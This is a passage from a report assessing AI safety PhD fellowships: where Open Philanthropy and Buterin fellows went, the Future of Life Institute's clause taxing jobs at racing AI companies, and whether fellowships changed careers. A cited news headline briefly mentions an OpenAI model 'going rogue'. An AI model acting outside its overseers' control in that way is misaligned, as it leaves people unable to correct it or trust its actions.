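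Who counts as working at a frontier AI company is also a matter of judgement. The number doing other work at such companies rises from two to three if Maddison's second job is included, and to four, a third of the group, if Gomez is too. Gomez's company, Cohere, also trains general language models, although it isn't usually named alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Counted strictly, one of the seven fellows in the class of 2018 went on to academic safety research, and two went on to other work at OpenAI. Each fellow is 14% of the class, so classifying even one person differently changes the percentages substantially. Given the fellowship's broad mandate, a low number of safety researchers isn't clearly a failure.

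### Academics who work on safety

Raghunathan's subject has changed the least since her selection. In 2018 she was a second-year student at Stanford who wanted machine learning to be provably reliable, especially when someone is trying to make it fail. She finished her PhD in 2021 and was a postdoc at Berkeley before moving to Carnegie Mellon, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan*. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, gave her an AI2050 Early Career Fellowship in 2022 for a project on making AI systems work in a wide range of conditions outside controlled settings.

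Raghunathan now studies different systems. *Aditi Raghunathan*, a profile by the machine learning podcast TWIML, describes her aim as understanding why frontier models fail and finding principled ways to make them more reliable and safer. That aim makes her a safety researcher even on the strict definition, though her earlier robustness work alone might have put her in the second row of the table.

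Open Philanthropy continued to support Aditi Raghunathan after her fellowship. Her speaker biography for the machine learning conference ICLR, *Aditi Raghunathan*, lists it among the funders of her research group, along with Schmidt, Apple and Google. In February 2026 she was one of 126 researchers to receive a Sloan Research Fellowship, a general award for early-career scientists, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Five CMU Faculty Members Named 2026 Sloan Research Fellows*.

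Ilyas was a first-year student at MIT when Open Philanthropy chose him in 2019. He finished his PhD there and then also moved to Stanford, where he became a Stein Fellow in the statistics department in autumn 2024. The department said in its notice of the appointment, *A new Stein Fellow for 2024*, that he studied how training data, learning algorithms and the setting where a model is used affect its performance. He hoped to find general principles for building predictable, reliable machine learning.

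He describes his motives differently in *Andrew Ilyas*, his profile on the Future of Life Institute's list of researchers interested in existential safety. He writes that people have trouble anticipating a model's failures and harms until it is too late, and that more predictable systems are fundamental to a good long-term outcome from AI. But the institute had asked him why he cared about AI existential safety, and anyone answering that would naturally connect their research to it. Based on the Stanford notice alone, he would count as a reliability researcher, and the strict total would fall from three to two.

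Jin is the only one of the eight 2022 Buterin fellows with a documented post-PhD job. Her classification is based on the Future of Life Institute's list of her lab's safety papers, so a reader who counted only work on existential risk might classify her differently too.

### Academics who mainly work on other subjects

Fong wanted to understand and improve the internal representations of neural networks when she received her award. Princeton University's *Ruth Fong: Teaching the creativity of computer science* reports that she finished her doctorate at Oxford in 2020 and deliberately looked for teaching jobs. She chose Princeton partly because its teaching load left time for research. She now teaches introductory computer science there, develops ways to explain trained AI models, and designs models that are interpretable from the start. She has also worked with a colleague's lab to study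 gender bias in machine learning.

Any university would count her research as interpretability. The strict table excludes her because she is a lecturer who mainly teaches and her stated purposes are explanation and fairness. A funder interested in how many people can teach students about the internals of neural networks might value her career more than her exclusion suggests.

Liu finished her doctorate at Berkeley in 2022, was a postdoc in Cornell's programme on AI, policy and practice, and became an assistant professor at Princeton in 2024. Her department's page, *Lydia Liu*, lists her interests as the theory of algorithmic decisions and the effects of AI on society. She has stayed close to the subject for which Open Philanthropy selected her. Whether a funder should count her as a success depends on whether it wanted AI to have good long-term effects in general, which was roughly the wording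 in 2019, or wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

Maddison's career is the hardest to fit into the employer codes. He was already a research scientist at DeepMind when Open Philanthropy chose him, so he was not still deciding between academia and industry. According to his CV, he has worked for DeepMind since 2018, spent 2019 and 2020 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and has been at Toronto since 2020.

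Maddison says on his website that he wants to know how the structure of real-world data affects the abilities AI systems acquire in training. He also hopes to build systems that learn from less data and to use them in medicine and biology. All this is basic or applied machine learning, with no stated link to safety. He too has held an AI2050 fellowship, so that award is poor evidence that its holder works on safety. In March 2026 the University of Toronto's statistics department listed him as on leave but gave no reason. He may have been spending more time at DeepMind than the table suggests.

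Of the fellows, Gauthier works furthest from the usual subjects of machine learning. According to his website, he is a postdoc in a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, where he builds computer models of how people understand and produce language and compares them with brain activity. He was already studying human language in MIT's department of brain and cognitive sciences in 2018, so this work continues his PhD.

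### The two researchers at OpenAI

Brown moved from working on poker to working on the reasoning abilities of language models. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) recalls that in 2015 his group at Carnegie Mellon challenged four leading professionals to 80,000 hands of poker, with $120,000 in prize money to make them try hard. The group's program lost by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that players use as a unit for measuring results.) Libratus, the later system that Open Philanthropy knew him for, beat professional players.

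The lecture's argument about language models is mainly economic. Companies had improved the models by training them on more data with more computing power, which was becoming very expensive. An answer from a model that did not reason first cost less than a cent. A reasoning model uses much more computation on each answer, so a company can improve the results without relying only on larger training runs.

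Brown was one of the people behind o1, an OpenAI model that works this way. *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Latent Space's interview with him, notes that OpenAI credited him and others in both the launch video and the system card, the document that reports a model's tests and risks. Being named on a system card doesn't mean that someone held a safety role, since the card may list many of the people who built the model.

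Brown's work has become more relevant to safety in one sense, because many safety researchers worry about systems that can speed up the development of their successors. In July 2026 he said that a newer OpenAI model was better at AI research than most human interns (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research Than Most Human Interns*). He is helping to make such systems more capable, which is capability research under the definition used here, whatever he thinks about the risks.

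Open Philanthropy chose Janner before he started his PhD. He wanted machines to solve problems as flexibly as people do, and at Berkeley he worked with Sergey Levine, a specialist in reinforcement learning. Janner writes in *Michael Janner* that he works on large language models, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT at OpenAI. The description was the same in April 2025 and March 2026, so it could be out of date. It doesn't mention safety, and neither did his 2018 biography.

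Both men's work at OpenAI follows fairly directly from what they were doing or planning when they received the award, and neither left a safety career to join a frontier AI company.

### Two founders and a robotics researcher

Gomez was already well known when he became a fellow. As an intern at Google in 2017, he had helped write *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the design most large language models are based on. He then paused his doctorate at Oxford to start Cohere, which trains and sells language models, and received the degree in 2024. He is still Cohere's chief executive, according to *Commissioner — Aidan Gomez*, a profile by the ITU, the United Nations agency whose AI for Good commission he belongs to.

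Mollman (2023) reported in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction* that by June 2023 Gomez was telling journalists that debates about whether AI could cause human extinction were an "absurd use of our time". He could hold that view and still meet the selection criterion of being interested in AI's large-scale effects, since extinction is only one possible effect. But a funder that gave the award because it feared a catastrophe had helped support someone who now argued publicly, as a chief executive, that people should spend less time on the subject.

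Adebayo also founded a company that trains language models, but its purpose is much closer to safety. He had wanted provable methods for making algorithms robust and reliable. He writes in *Julius Adebayo* that Open Philanthropy supported his PhD at MIT, and that he was a postdoc at Prescient Design, a biotechnology group, from 2022 to 2023. He then co-founded Guide Labs to build models that people can audit and steer.

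Guide Labs wants to build models that are easier to explain from the start, whereas most interpretability researchers try to understand finished models. According to a TechCrunch report summarised by MIT News, the company's language model can trace every token, or piece of text, it produces to its origins in the training data. The company tells investors and customers in its Y Combinator description, *Guide Labs*, that ordinary foundation models are hard to understand and therefore hard to align.

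The strict table doesn't count Adebayo's post as a safety role, because Guide Labs sells access to its models, and customers can want explanations for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as finding an error in a scientific prediction. A reader could reasonably classify the post as safety work, which would bring the strict total to four, including one safety role at a company.

Berkenkamp's work on robots raises the same problem. At Bosch he was using a system's own uncertainty to improve its decisions while it learns, according to the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Felix Berkenkamp* page. His aims included getting the system to learn from less data and to stay within set safety limits. For example, a robot arm learning by trial and error should never try a movement that could hit someone. This is research on the safety of an AI system, but it addresses ordinary accidents,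 which the Future of Life Institute's definition leaves out by default.

### Who finished the PhD

At least nine of the twelve fellows finished their doctorates. For Berkenkamp, Brown and Jin, the evidence covers their current jobs but not whether they finished, though Jin is an assistant professor, and assistant professors nearly always have a doctorate. Gomez is the only fellow known to have interrupted his doctorate for a company, and he completed it later.

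This is weak evidence about the programme as a whole. The class of 2018 doctorates with known dates are from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Students chosen in 2021 or 2022 were in the middle of their degrees when AI companies began to hire and grow much faster, and they probably had better reasons to leave. Most of the fellows whose careers are still untraced are from this later group.

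### Why it is too early to judge the recent classes

Liu received her fellowship in 2019, finished her PhD in 2022 and started her present job in 2024. Ilyas was also chosen in 2019 and was still in a temporary post at Stanford five years later. A student who started a five-year PhD in 2022, as Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein planned to do, would finish in about 2027 and, after a two-year postdoc, start a first permanent job in about 2029.

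Counting only the 2022 fellows who already have jobs would be misleading. The count would include fellows who were close to finishing when they were chosen, like Gleave, who was in his fifth year, and fellows who left early, perhaps for a company. Students who want to become professors take longest to appear in such a count, so an early count would probably understate the share who go into academia.

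The Future of Life Institute's list is little help in finding out where its fellows worked afterwards. It gives a university for nearly all of them, but that may be where they held the award. Jin's entry has a new job and a new university, which suggests that the institute updates some entries, but an entry that still lists Berkeley doesn't show that the person is still studying there.

The rates exclude the 30 Cooperative AI fellows, the first of whom received their awards in January 2025. Including them would lower every percentage only because they have not had time to take a job.

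### Comparison with shorter safety fellowships

People who went through shorter programmes seem to stay in AI safety much more often. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* (2025), Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of participants in nine fellowships, which typically last a few months. The largest group, 218 people, came from MATS. Clay estimated that 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. In reply to a reader, he estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, were working at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams.

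The equivalent figures for the doctoral fellows are far apart from these.

| Group | Working on safety | Other work at frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Short fellowships, 647 profiles | about 80% | about 4.5% |
| Open Phil class of 2018, 7 people | 14% to 43% | 29% |
| All traced doctoral fellows, 12 people | 25% to 58% | 17% |

Some of the difference comes from the methods. Clay used only the LinkedIn profiles of people who listed the fellowship there, and someone who had left for an unrelated career would have less reason to list it. He included current participants, who are in AI safety almost by definition. Because he produced the figures quickly, he extracted the data partly with AI tools and judged by eye who worked in safety, without a formal definition. He called the figures directional. One reader was very surprised that the share was so high.

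The short fellowships also trained many people who were never likely to build models. GovAI, Talos, Tarbell and IAPS, which focus mostly on policy, governance or journalism, account for 213 of the entries in Clay's table. Even if all 30 people in non-safety work at frontier AI companies came from the other five programmes, they would make up about 6.6% of those programmes' entries. That is well below the two in seven among doctoral fellows, though the doctoral figure would have halved if one of those two people had chosen differently.

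The most important difference is probably who applied. People usually join a short safety fellowship because they want a career in safety, and the selectors look for that. Open Philanthropy's early fellows had much more varied interests, and many had the skills that AI companies wanted. The closest match in Clay's data might be PIBBS, a fellowship he describes as aimed at PhDs, but he gave no separate figures for where its 31 participants went.

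MATS has also asked its former participants to categorise their own work, and the answers show how uncertain these labels are. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three people who had completed the programme before winter 2023–24 chose "working/interning on AI capabilities". One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of a model's training. Another described their job at Anthropic as both alignment and pretraining. The third was working at an incubator on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which would count as safety work under the rules used for the doctoral fellows.

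Other machine learning PhDs from the same departments and years would be a better comparison group than either set of alumni. They had similar training and faced the same job market, so a difference in how many went into safety would be harder to attribute to the sort of person who applies to a safety programme.

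## The Future of Life Institute's condition on joining AI companies

Every new Buterin fellow must confirm a short declaration about later jobs. The fellow acknowledges the Future of Life Institute's assessment that moving from the fellowship to certain AI companies, even to a safety team, is "a net negative for humanity". The fellow also agrees to donate half of their gross pay each month, including any bonuses and stock options, if they take such a job within two years of completing the fellowship. The donations go to a charity that the fellow and the institute both accept.

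The condition covers companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or artificial superintelligence (ASI) and are not pushing for strong binding regulation of AI. AGI usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. ASI would far surpass human ability. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples, so other companies could also count.

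Fellows only have to be aware of the institute's assessment, so someone who thinks it is wrong about safety teams can sign honestly. They can still take the job if they are willing to pay.

Postdoctoral fellows make the same declaration, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page. The institute's page on its US-China governance fellowship, which pays PhD students the same amounts, has no such declaration. AI companies also hire policy researchers, so it isn't obvious why only the technical fellows should have to make one.

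### When the clause appeared and whom it binds

The terms announced when the fellowship began in autumn 2021 covered funding, workshops and eligibility. The more detailed call for the class of 2024 added that fellows who changed supervisor needed confirmation of support from the new one. Neither announcement mentioned jobs after the PhD.

The clause appears on the page for the round that closed in November 2025, so the class of 2026 very probably had to accept it, and the class of 2025 may have too. ResearchConnect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*, a summary of the November 2025 call, omits the clause, but it also omits the need for a supervisor's support, so the omission proves little. The present wording can't be older than 2023, because xAI was founded that year.

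Earlier fellows accepted their awards under other terms, and a later change to a web page would not normally bind them. The condition therefore covers very few people. The class of 2026 has three members, one of whom, Yawen Duan, was originally in the class of 2023 and may have signed before the clause existed. If the condition also binds the class of 2025, it covers at most five PhD fellows. The institute lists no postdoctoral fellows after the class of 2024.

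A 2026 fellow whose PhD takes five years would finish in 2031 and be free of the condition in 2033. Any discussion of how the clause works in practice must therefore rely mostly on its wording.

### What half of gross pay would cost

Suppose a fellow joins one of the named companies on a salary of $300,000, with shares worth $1.2 million that vest (become the employee's property) evenly over four years. Gross pay is $600,000 a year, half of it in shares. These figures are invented, as is the flat tax rate of 40%, which simplifies a much more complicated calculation.

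| | No donation | Donation fully deductible | Donation not deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross pay | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Donation | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Tax at 40% | $240,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| Left for the fellow | $360,000 | $180,000 | $60,000 |

Because the clause applies to gross pay, its effect depends on whether the donation is tax-deductible. American taxpayers can usually deduct gifts to charity from their taxable income, within limits, and the clause then halves what the fellow keeps. If the agreed charity did not qualify for a deduction where the fellow pays tax, the fellow would keep only a sixth of what they otherwise would.

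Shares in a private company add another difficulty, because employees often can't sell them when they like. If the tax on the shares fell due at vesting, this fellow would have to pay it from a salary already halved by the donation. If the donation were deductible, the fellow would have $30,000 in cash left for the year, along with $150,000 in unsold shares. Without the deduction, the fellow would be $90,000 short of cash. Some companies reduce this problem by arranging for the tax to fall due only when employees can sell.

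Stock options are harder still. An option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so it may be worth almost nothing when the company grants it and a great deal years later. Employees usually can't transfer options to a charity, and the declaration doesn't specify whether the fellow should value them at grant, vesting or sale. These values could easily differ by more than the salary. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) gives a sense of the sums involved at one of the named companies.

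The institute pays a PhD student in the United States a stipend of $200,000 over five years. The fellow in this example would give away more than that in the first year of the job, but with the deduction would still keep $180,000 after tax. A Buterin postdoctoral fellow receives $80,000 before tax, so a fellow who cared only about money would take the job even with the clause.

Donating half also fits awkwardly with the institute's stated aim of a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. A fellow who keeps half of a valuable shareholding still gains when the company's value rises. In the example, a rule that took all of the shares and none of the salary would cost the fellow the same $300,000 a year but leave them no stake in the company. The institute may also have wanted to discourage fellows from joining AI companies, and taking part of their salary does more to discourage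 them.

### What the wording leaves open

The declaration doesn't say when the donations end. They might stop two years after the fellowship, or continue for as long as the fellow stays at the company. A fellow who joins a company after 24 months owes nothing under either reading, but one who joins after 23 months would donate for one month under the first and possibly for the rest of their career under the second.

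The two years run from "completing" the fellowship, and it is also unclear what counts as completing it. A student who drops out in the third year to join OpenAI has arguably never completed it, so the clause, read literally, would not apply to the person who left soonest. The institute can hardly have intended that. It is similarly unclear whether the clause covers internships during the PhD, which come before completion but are often how students get hired.

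If the fellow and the institute can't agree on a charity, the declaration provides no way to settle the matter. It also doesn't exclude the institute, which is a non-profit, from being the recipient. It's unclear who decides whether a company outside the five named ones is racing, or whether a named company comes off the list after changing its policies. The award letter may cover some of these points.

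It is doubtful that the institute could enforce the promise. Fellows make it in return for the award, so a court might treat it as part of a contract. But courts can be reluctant to enforce an agreement that leaves an essential point, such as who gets the money, for the parties to settle later. California, where several of the named companies are based, also voids most contracts that restrain people from taking a lawful job, and a fellow's lawyer could argue that a charge of half of gross pay is close to such a restraint. The declaration also doesn't require fellows to report their pay. By the time a dispute arose, the institute would have paid out the whole fellowship and would have nothing left to withhold.

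So the clause probably depends mostly on fellows keeping their word. That might be enough, since people who have publicly chosen a career in reducing catastrophic risk have reputations to lose. But a firmer arrangement is possible. In a comment on the post *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, one person reports having made a legally binding pledge of half their equity to charity, the most their employer's donation match would cover. If a Buterin fellow's employer offered a similar match, the charity could receive twice what the fellow gave.

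### Whether safety staff do harm by joining

The declaration contains the institute's conclusion but not the argument for it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, gives some of the reasoning in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (Tegmark, 2025), which does not mention the fellowship. He divides people who work on AI safety into two camps. The first camp thinks that superintelligence is inevitable, for example because of capitalism or competition with China, and that it would be better for their own company or country to build it. The second thinks nobody should race to build it, because it might be uncontrollable or cause human extinction.

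To justify the clause, the institute must also hold that the named companies are racing, that the race makes a catastrophe more likely, and that a safety researcher who joins one of them adds more to the danger than their work removes. Critics can accept the first two claims and still reject the third.

Some employees of these companies agree that there is a race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Fortune (2026) reported. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. He feared it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His testimony therefore supports the claim about racing much better than it supports the claim that safety work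 at Anthropic is already futile.

A safety researcher who joins an AI company could make matters worse in several ways. Research that makes models more dependable also makes them easier to sell. A respected safety team can reassure politicians who might otherwise regulate, and it can attract other talented people. Fortune (2024) suggested that declining trust in OpenAI's leadership might be helping rivals such as Anthropic to recruit researchers. Each researcher who joins also leaves one fewer outsider who can criticise the companies without risking their income.

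Coxon, for example, gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees' stock there vests after six. He kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Axios adds that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and had presumably received their stock. Some people speak out even with money at stake, but there is no way to count how many have kept quiet because of it.

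On the other hand, people inside a company can study its most advanced models before release and may be able to change them. Jan Leike's career is evidence for both views. He co-led the OpenAI team responsible for understanding and controlling the risks of future powerful systems, and resigned in 2024, complaining that safety there "has taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic to do almost the same job. His new team was to work on automating alignment research and on scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise systems that are better than they are at a task. A safety team can evidently lose arguments inside a company, but Leike still thought that another frontier AI company was the best place to continue his work.

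Company research can also help people outside. Anthropic runs a fellowship of its own for safety researchers, with funding and mentors from the company. It has had more than 200 participants since early 2025, over 65% of whom have published work from the programme. The institute has chosen 17 PhD fellows since 2022. If the published work is useful, it benefits researchers who would never take a job at Anthropic, though the company chooses the questions and gets the credit. (Whether a Buterin fellow who joined this programme would have taken a "job" is one more thing the clause leaves unclear.)

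A commenter on Tegmark's post describes a position that fits neither of his camps, which is that people should try for global coordination but also invest in safety in case that fails, and that a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop on its own. Someone who believes this could support strict regulation and still join a safety team. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to the post, also rejects the division into two camps as counterproductive. Tegmark warns against assuming that people's views follow from who funds them. He mentions an employee of a leading company who shared his position but was afraid to sign a public statement, and the clause makes no exception for such a person.

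The effect of a fellow joining an AI company also depends on who would otherwise get the job. If the company could easily hire somebody almost as good, the fellow's decision changes little inside the company. The bigger effect might then be outside, where independent safety researchers are scarcer and the institute has just spent five years supporting one. This would be a more modest but stronger justification for the clause. The institute could reasonably ask people not to take its money and leave at once for a far richer employer, without claiming that every safety job at these companies is bad for humanity. The published evidence doesn't come close to establishing that claim for all such jobs, which range from testing a model for dangerous abilities to making a chatbot more polite.

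### The regulation condition in 2026

The clause covers a company only if it is both racing and failing to push for strong binding regulation. In principle, a company could leave the list without slowing down if it campaigned for strict laws. Several of the named companies moved toward such campaigning in 2026.

In June, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt work on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies later signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which asks for technical and governance tools to buy time to deal with emerging risks. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and senior executives from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In September, Reuters reported that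 OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

OpenAI's call comes closest to meeting the condition, since mandatory rules are binding by definition. The petition is weaker evidence because its signatories are people rather than companies and "governance tools" could mean voluntary agreements. A chief executive's signature does, however, come close to a company position. In June, Anthropic called for an option to pause, and a law would be only one way to create it.

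The draft Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress released in June, shows why it is hard to judge how strong the rules have to be. It would require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors to assess whether their precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. As drafted, the bill did not oblige companies to follow the auditors' advice, though an aide to one sponsor told Transformer that the final version would. The bill would also prevent states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. A company that lobbied for it would be supporting both binding federal audits and fewer state laws, and people who worry about AI risk disagree about whether that is a good trade.

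On an ordinary reading of the second condition, the events of 2026 make it doubtful that OpenAI and Anthropic still meet it. The institute could reply that a few statements are not a sustained push, or that the rules these companies want are too weak. The declaration still names both companies, so a fellow signing today would be wise to assume that it covers the named companies whatever they now advocate.

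The Future of Life Institute already has a more systematic way to compare companies, its AI Safety Index. According to the institute's website, independent experts graded nine companies in six areas for the July 2026 edition. The declaration doesn't use these grades. Tying the condition to them would give companies a reason to improve and make fellows' obligations clearer, though those obligations could then change with each edition.

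People also disagree about whether pushing for strong regulation is the right test of an employer. In a comment on Tegmark's post, an OpenAI employee supports thoughtful regulation but opposes the 2025 statement for which Tegmark was collecting signatures. The employee argues that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a prohibition would probably drive its development into secrecy. The employee also encourages colleagues who disagree to sign, and doesn't expect them to suffer for it.

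Vitalik Buterin himself has doubts about large political campaigns on AI. He has distanced himself from the institute's political work, as reported in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. He fears that such campaigns could produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", and he prefers to fund defensive technology, such as secure hardware. By his account, the institute explained its turn to politics by the approach of AGI and the need to counter the lobbying money of large AI companies. That explanation fits the difference between the launch terms of 2021 and the clause, but the article doesn't mention the fellowship, and Buterin may have no view on its conditions. (The article also says that the institute raised around $500 million from the cryptocurrency he gave it, well below Longterm Wiki's figure.)

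### Whether the clause changes where people work

The clause could put off good applicants who want to keep their options open. A 22-year-old student may have no plans to join a company but still hesitate to promise half of an unknown future income. The best students also tend to have other offers, including fellowships without such a condition. Gilgallon (2021), in *FLI November 2021 Newsletter*, reported that the first round attracted applicants from 18 countries, but that was before the clause existed. Without comparable figures for the 2025 round, nobody outside the institute can tell whether interest fell.

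If the clause does deter some students from applying, it may appear more effective than it is. Students who already intend to join a frontier AI company will apply elsewhere, leaving applicants who were likely to stay in academia or join a non-profit anyway. Few of them would then go to the named companies, even if the clause had changed nobody's mind.

The two-year restriction is not long for fellows who accept it. Many academics do a postdoc of about that length anyway, and a new PhD who spends the two years in one can then join a frontier AI company without owing anything. A Buterin postdoc would extend the restriction, because it lasts up to three years and carries its own two-year condition. Fellows can also go straight to a government body, a non-profit or a smaller company that isn't trying to build AGI.

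Even a delay could be useful to the institute. A researcher who spends two more years at a university can publish independent work, teach, and perhaps find a permanent post they would rather not leave. But the delay is a drawback if safety work inside companies is valuable, and a bigger one for anyone who expects very powerful AI soon. Coxon wrote that some people who build AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The first fellows known to be covered by the clause may not finish their PhDs before then.

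### Public reaction and the pause

Fellows and other researchers seem to have said little about the clause in public. The arguments about Tegmark's two camps concern the same disagreement, but they were about a petition, not a condition on a student's future salary. The clause binds so few fellows, none of whom has had to pay yet, that the lack of discussion doesn't show that researchers approve.

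The Future of Life Institute has given no reason for pausing its fellowships beyond wanting to rethink the programme. In its notice, the institute praises past fellows for advancing critical research and joining leading institutions, but doesn't mention the clause on joining AI companies, the companies themselves or any shortage of money. The pause also applies to the US-China governance fellowship, whose students don't have to sign a declaration about joining AI companies.

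## Whether the money changed what the fellows did

The clause on AI companies could only affect where Buterin fellows worked after their PhDs, but a fellowship could change much more, including whether someone did a PhD and what they studied. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what a fellow did and what the same person would have done without the award. Nobody can observe the latter, so a funder has to estimate it from other people, ideally applicants who narrowly missed out. None of the three funders appears to have published such an estimate.

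### Four ways a fellowship could matter

An award could let someone do a PhD they otherwise couldn't. It could also free a student to change topic, bring fellows into a community, or lend prestige to AI safety. Each effect would leave different evidence.

If the money made PhDs possible, some rejected applicants should have given up on a PhD or dropped out. Open Philanthropy's fellowship probably made few PhDs possible, since 35 of its 41 fellows had already started, though it might have kept a few of them from leaving. In the programme that still pays for graduate study, the funder now looks for people to whom its money would make a difference. According to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* page, it wants to fund people who can't find enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding restricts their research or requires them to teach. One recipient, Cecil Abungu,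 says that without his grant he would probably have had to do other work to finance his PhD in law and AI at Cambridge. By his account, the grant gave him more time for a PhD he would have done anyway.

If the fellowships changed what students worked on, winners should have moved further from their original topics in the two or three years after applying than rejected applicants did. Biographies and publication lists give a rough idea of how far winners moved. Aditi Raghunathan, Lydia Liu and Jon Gauthier all stayed close to the subjects they had when Open Philanthropy chose them. But an award can also help a student stay on a subject that no grant would pay for, and a publication list can't show that.

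When in their studies students win the award may also matter. In *How the NSF Graduate Research Fellowship is slowly turning into a dissertation*, Hawks argues that students who win funding at the end of college can choose a graduate programme independently. One who wins in the second year of graduate school has usually developed the proposal with a mentor, so the money ties them more closely to that mentor. Hawks was writing about a general science fellowship, but most Open Phil fellows were in this later position.

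Papers, jobs or changes of plan that began when fellows met each other would be evidence of a community. Three fellows from two programmes co-wrote the paper on goal misgeneralization by Abdel Sadek and colleagues. But at least two of them had already worked with David Krueger, so his lab explains the collaboration at least as well as the fellowships do.

The effect of prestige is the hardest to detect, because it would mostly influence people who never received an award. If fellowships made AI safety respectable in a department, other students and professors there should have taken up the subject faster than those in similar departments without fellows. Berkeley has had 22 of the 83 recipients, but it also has Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which could easily have had the same influence.

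### The argument for more scholarships

In the forum post that Catherine Olsson commented on, the author argued for up to three scholarships a year for safety PhD students by comparing them with people who already had funding. Funders were supporting the Open Phil fellows as well as doctoral students and research scholars at Oxford, and an established safety researcher had funded three people himself. The author reasoned that safety PhD students around the world included these groups and were not much weaker on average. Funders also paid for students in philosophy, economics and biosecurity. If those grants were worthwhile, the author argued, the proposed scholarships should be too.

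Olsson replied that a large group can be much weaker on average than the strong group inside it, and that the author needed evidence to claim otherwise. The author then narrowed the claim, saying that safety students at universities ranked roughly 10th to 30th looked about as good as the groups other than the Open Phil fellows.

The post's author also anticipated several objections. One was that the students still looking for money might be the weaker ones. The author suggested requiring a place at a top-ten university, which is hard to reconcile with the later defence of students at lower-ranked universities. Evaluators would need to read about a hundred applications a year, which the author thought was little work for five years of research by three students. Another objection was that a funder could pay professors and let them choose. The author answered that a student keen on a new topic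 is one of the best ways to get a professor interested in it.

The most serious challenge came from the commenter who suspected Open Philanthropy of buying prestige for safety. This person doubted that a scholarship would give students much freedom. As the commenter understood it, good candidates rarely go without funding, especially in the United States, and even students with their own money usually need to work on something that excites their supervisor if they want much help. The commenter thought a scholarship might still help students in more mundane ways, such as by letting them live closer to the lab.

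The author replied that students would choose supervisors who were already interested in safety. That deals with the risk of an unsympathetic supervisor, but it also reduces what the scholarship can achieve, because a professor who works on safety may well have a grant for that work. The scholarship would then help most when a sympathetic professor has no money to take on another student. The author made roughly this point in reply to the claim that good candidates get funded anyway, arguing that funders should ask how much good it does to support the next unfunded student, however few there are. The author added that PhD students need less supervision than master's students or independent researchers, publish more respectable work, and are more likely to stay in the field.

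The comparison with other groups is the weakest part of the argument. It shows that funders should be consistent, but the grants to the other groups might also have changed very little. Another commenter guessed that funding accounted for only about 15% of the impact of the Oxford programmes. If so, a scholarship that provided only money would lose most of the benefit.

### Why successful fellows are weak evidence

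The three programmes accept between 1% and 9% of applicants and try to pick those most likely to do well. Many of these people would have done well without the award. When a former fellow becomes a professor, the funder's panel deserves some credit for spotting talent, but the money may have made no difference to the fellow's career.

Suppose a funder can support one of two groups of ten students at $212,000 per person, the average cost of Open Philanthropy's fellowship. Students in the first group are already committed to AI safety, and the award raises the share who become safety researchers from 60% to 70%. Students in the second group are less certain, and the award raises that share from 20% to 50%. These percentages are invented.

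| | Committed group | Uncertain group |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers without the award | 6 | 2 |
| Safety researchers with the award | 7 | 5 |
| Additional researchers | 1 | 3 |
| Cost per safety researcher among the fellows | $303,000 | $424,000 |
| Cost per additional researcher | $2,120,000 | $707,000 |

A funder that counted its fellows' jobs would prefer the first group, although the money has three times as much effect in the second. Picking the most promising applicants can therefore mean picking those the award affects least. The example greatly simplifies by treating all researchers as equally valuable. Greatly improving one already committed student's work could be worth more than adding a researcher of average ability.

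When an award saves a department money, the department may use it to fund another student, who may or may not work on AI safety. The table also leaves out these students.

### Comparing winners with runners-up

A better estimate would compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. If a panel funds the best ten of a hundred applicants, the tenth and eleventh are probably almost equally promising. If the tenth does better than the eleventh across many years of awards, the award is a likely explanation.

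Researchers have made a similar comparison for the US National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship, a general award for science and engineering students. The foundation publishes the names of its runners-up, whom it calls honorable mentions. Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021), in *Training across the academy*, followed 3,678 winners and runners-up from 1995 to 2005 for ten years after they applied. They matched people of the same sex and field at similar universities who had applied in the same year, and accounted for earlier publications. They assumed that runners-up mostly paid for their PhDs by working as research or teaching assistants.

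| Outcome | Winners | Runners-up | Estimated effect of the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed a PhD | 87% | 82% | 2.5 points |
| First job a postdoc | 47% | 41% | 5.7 points |
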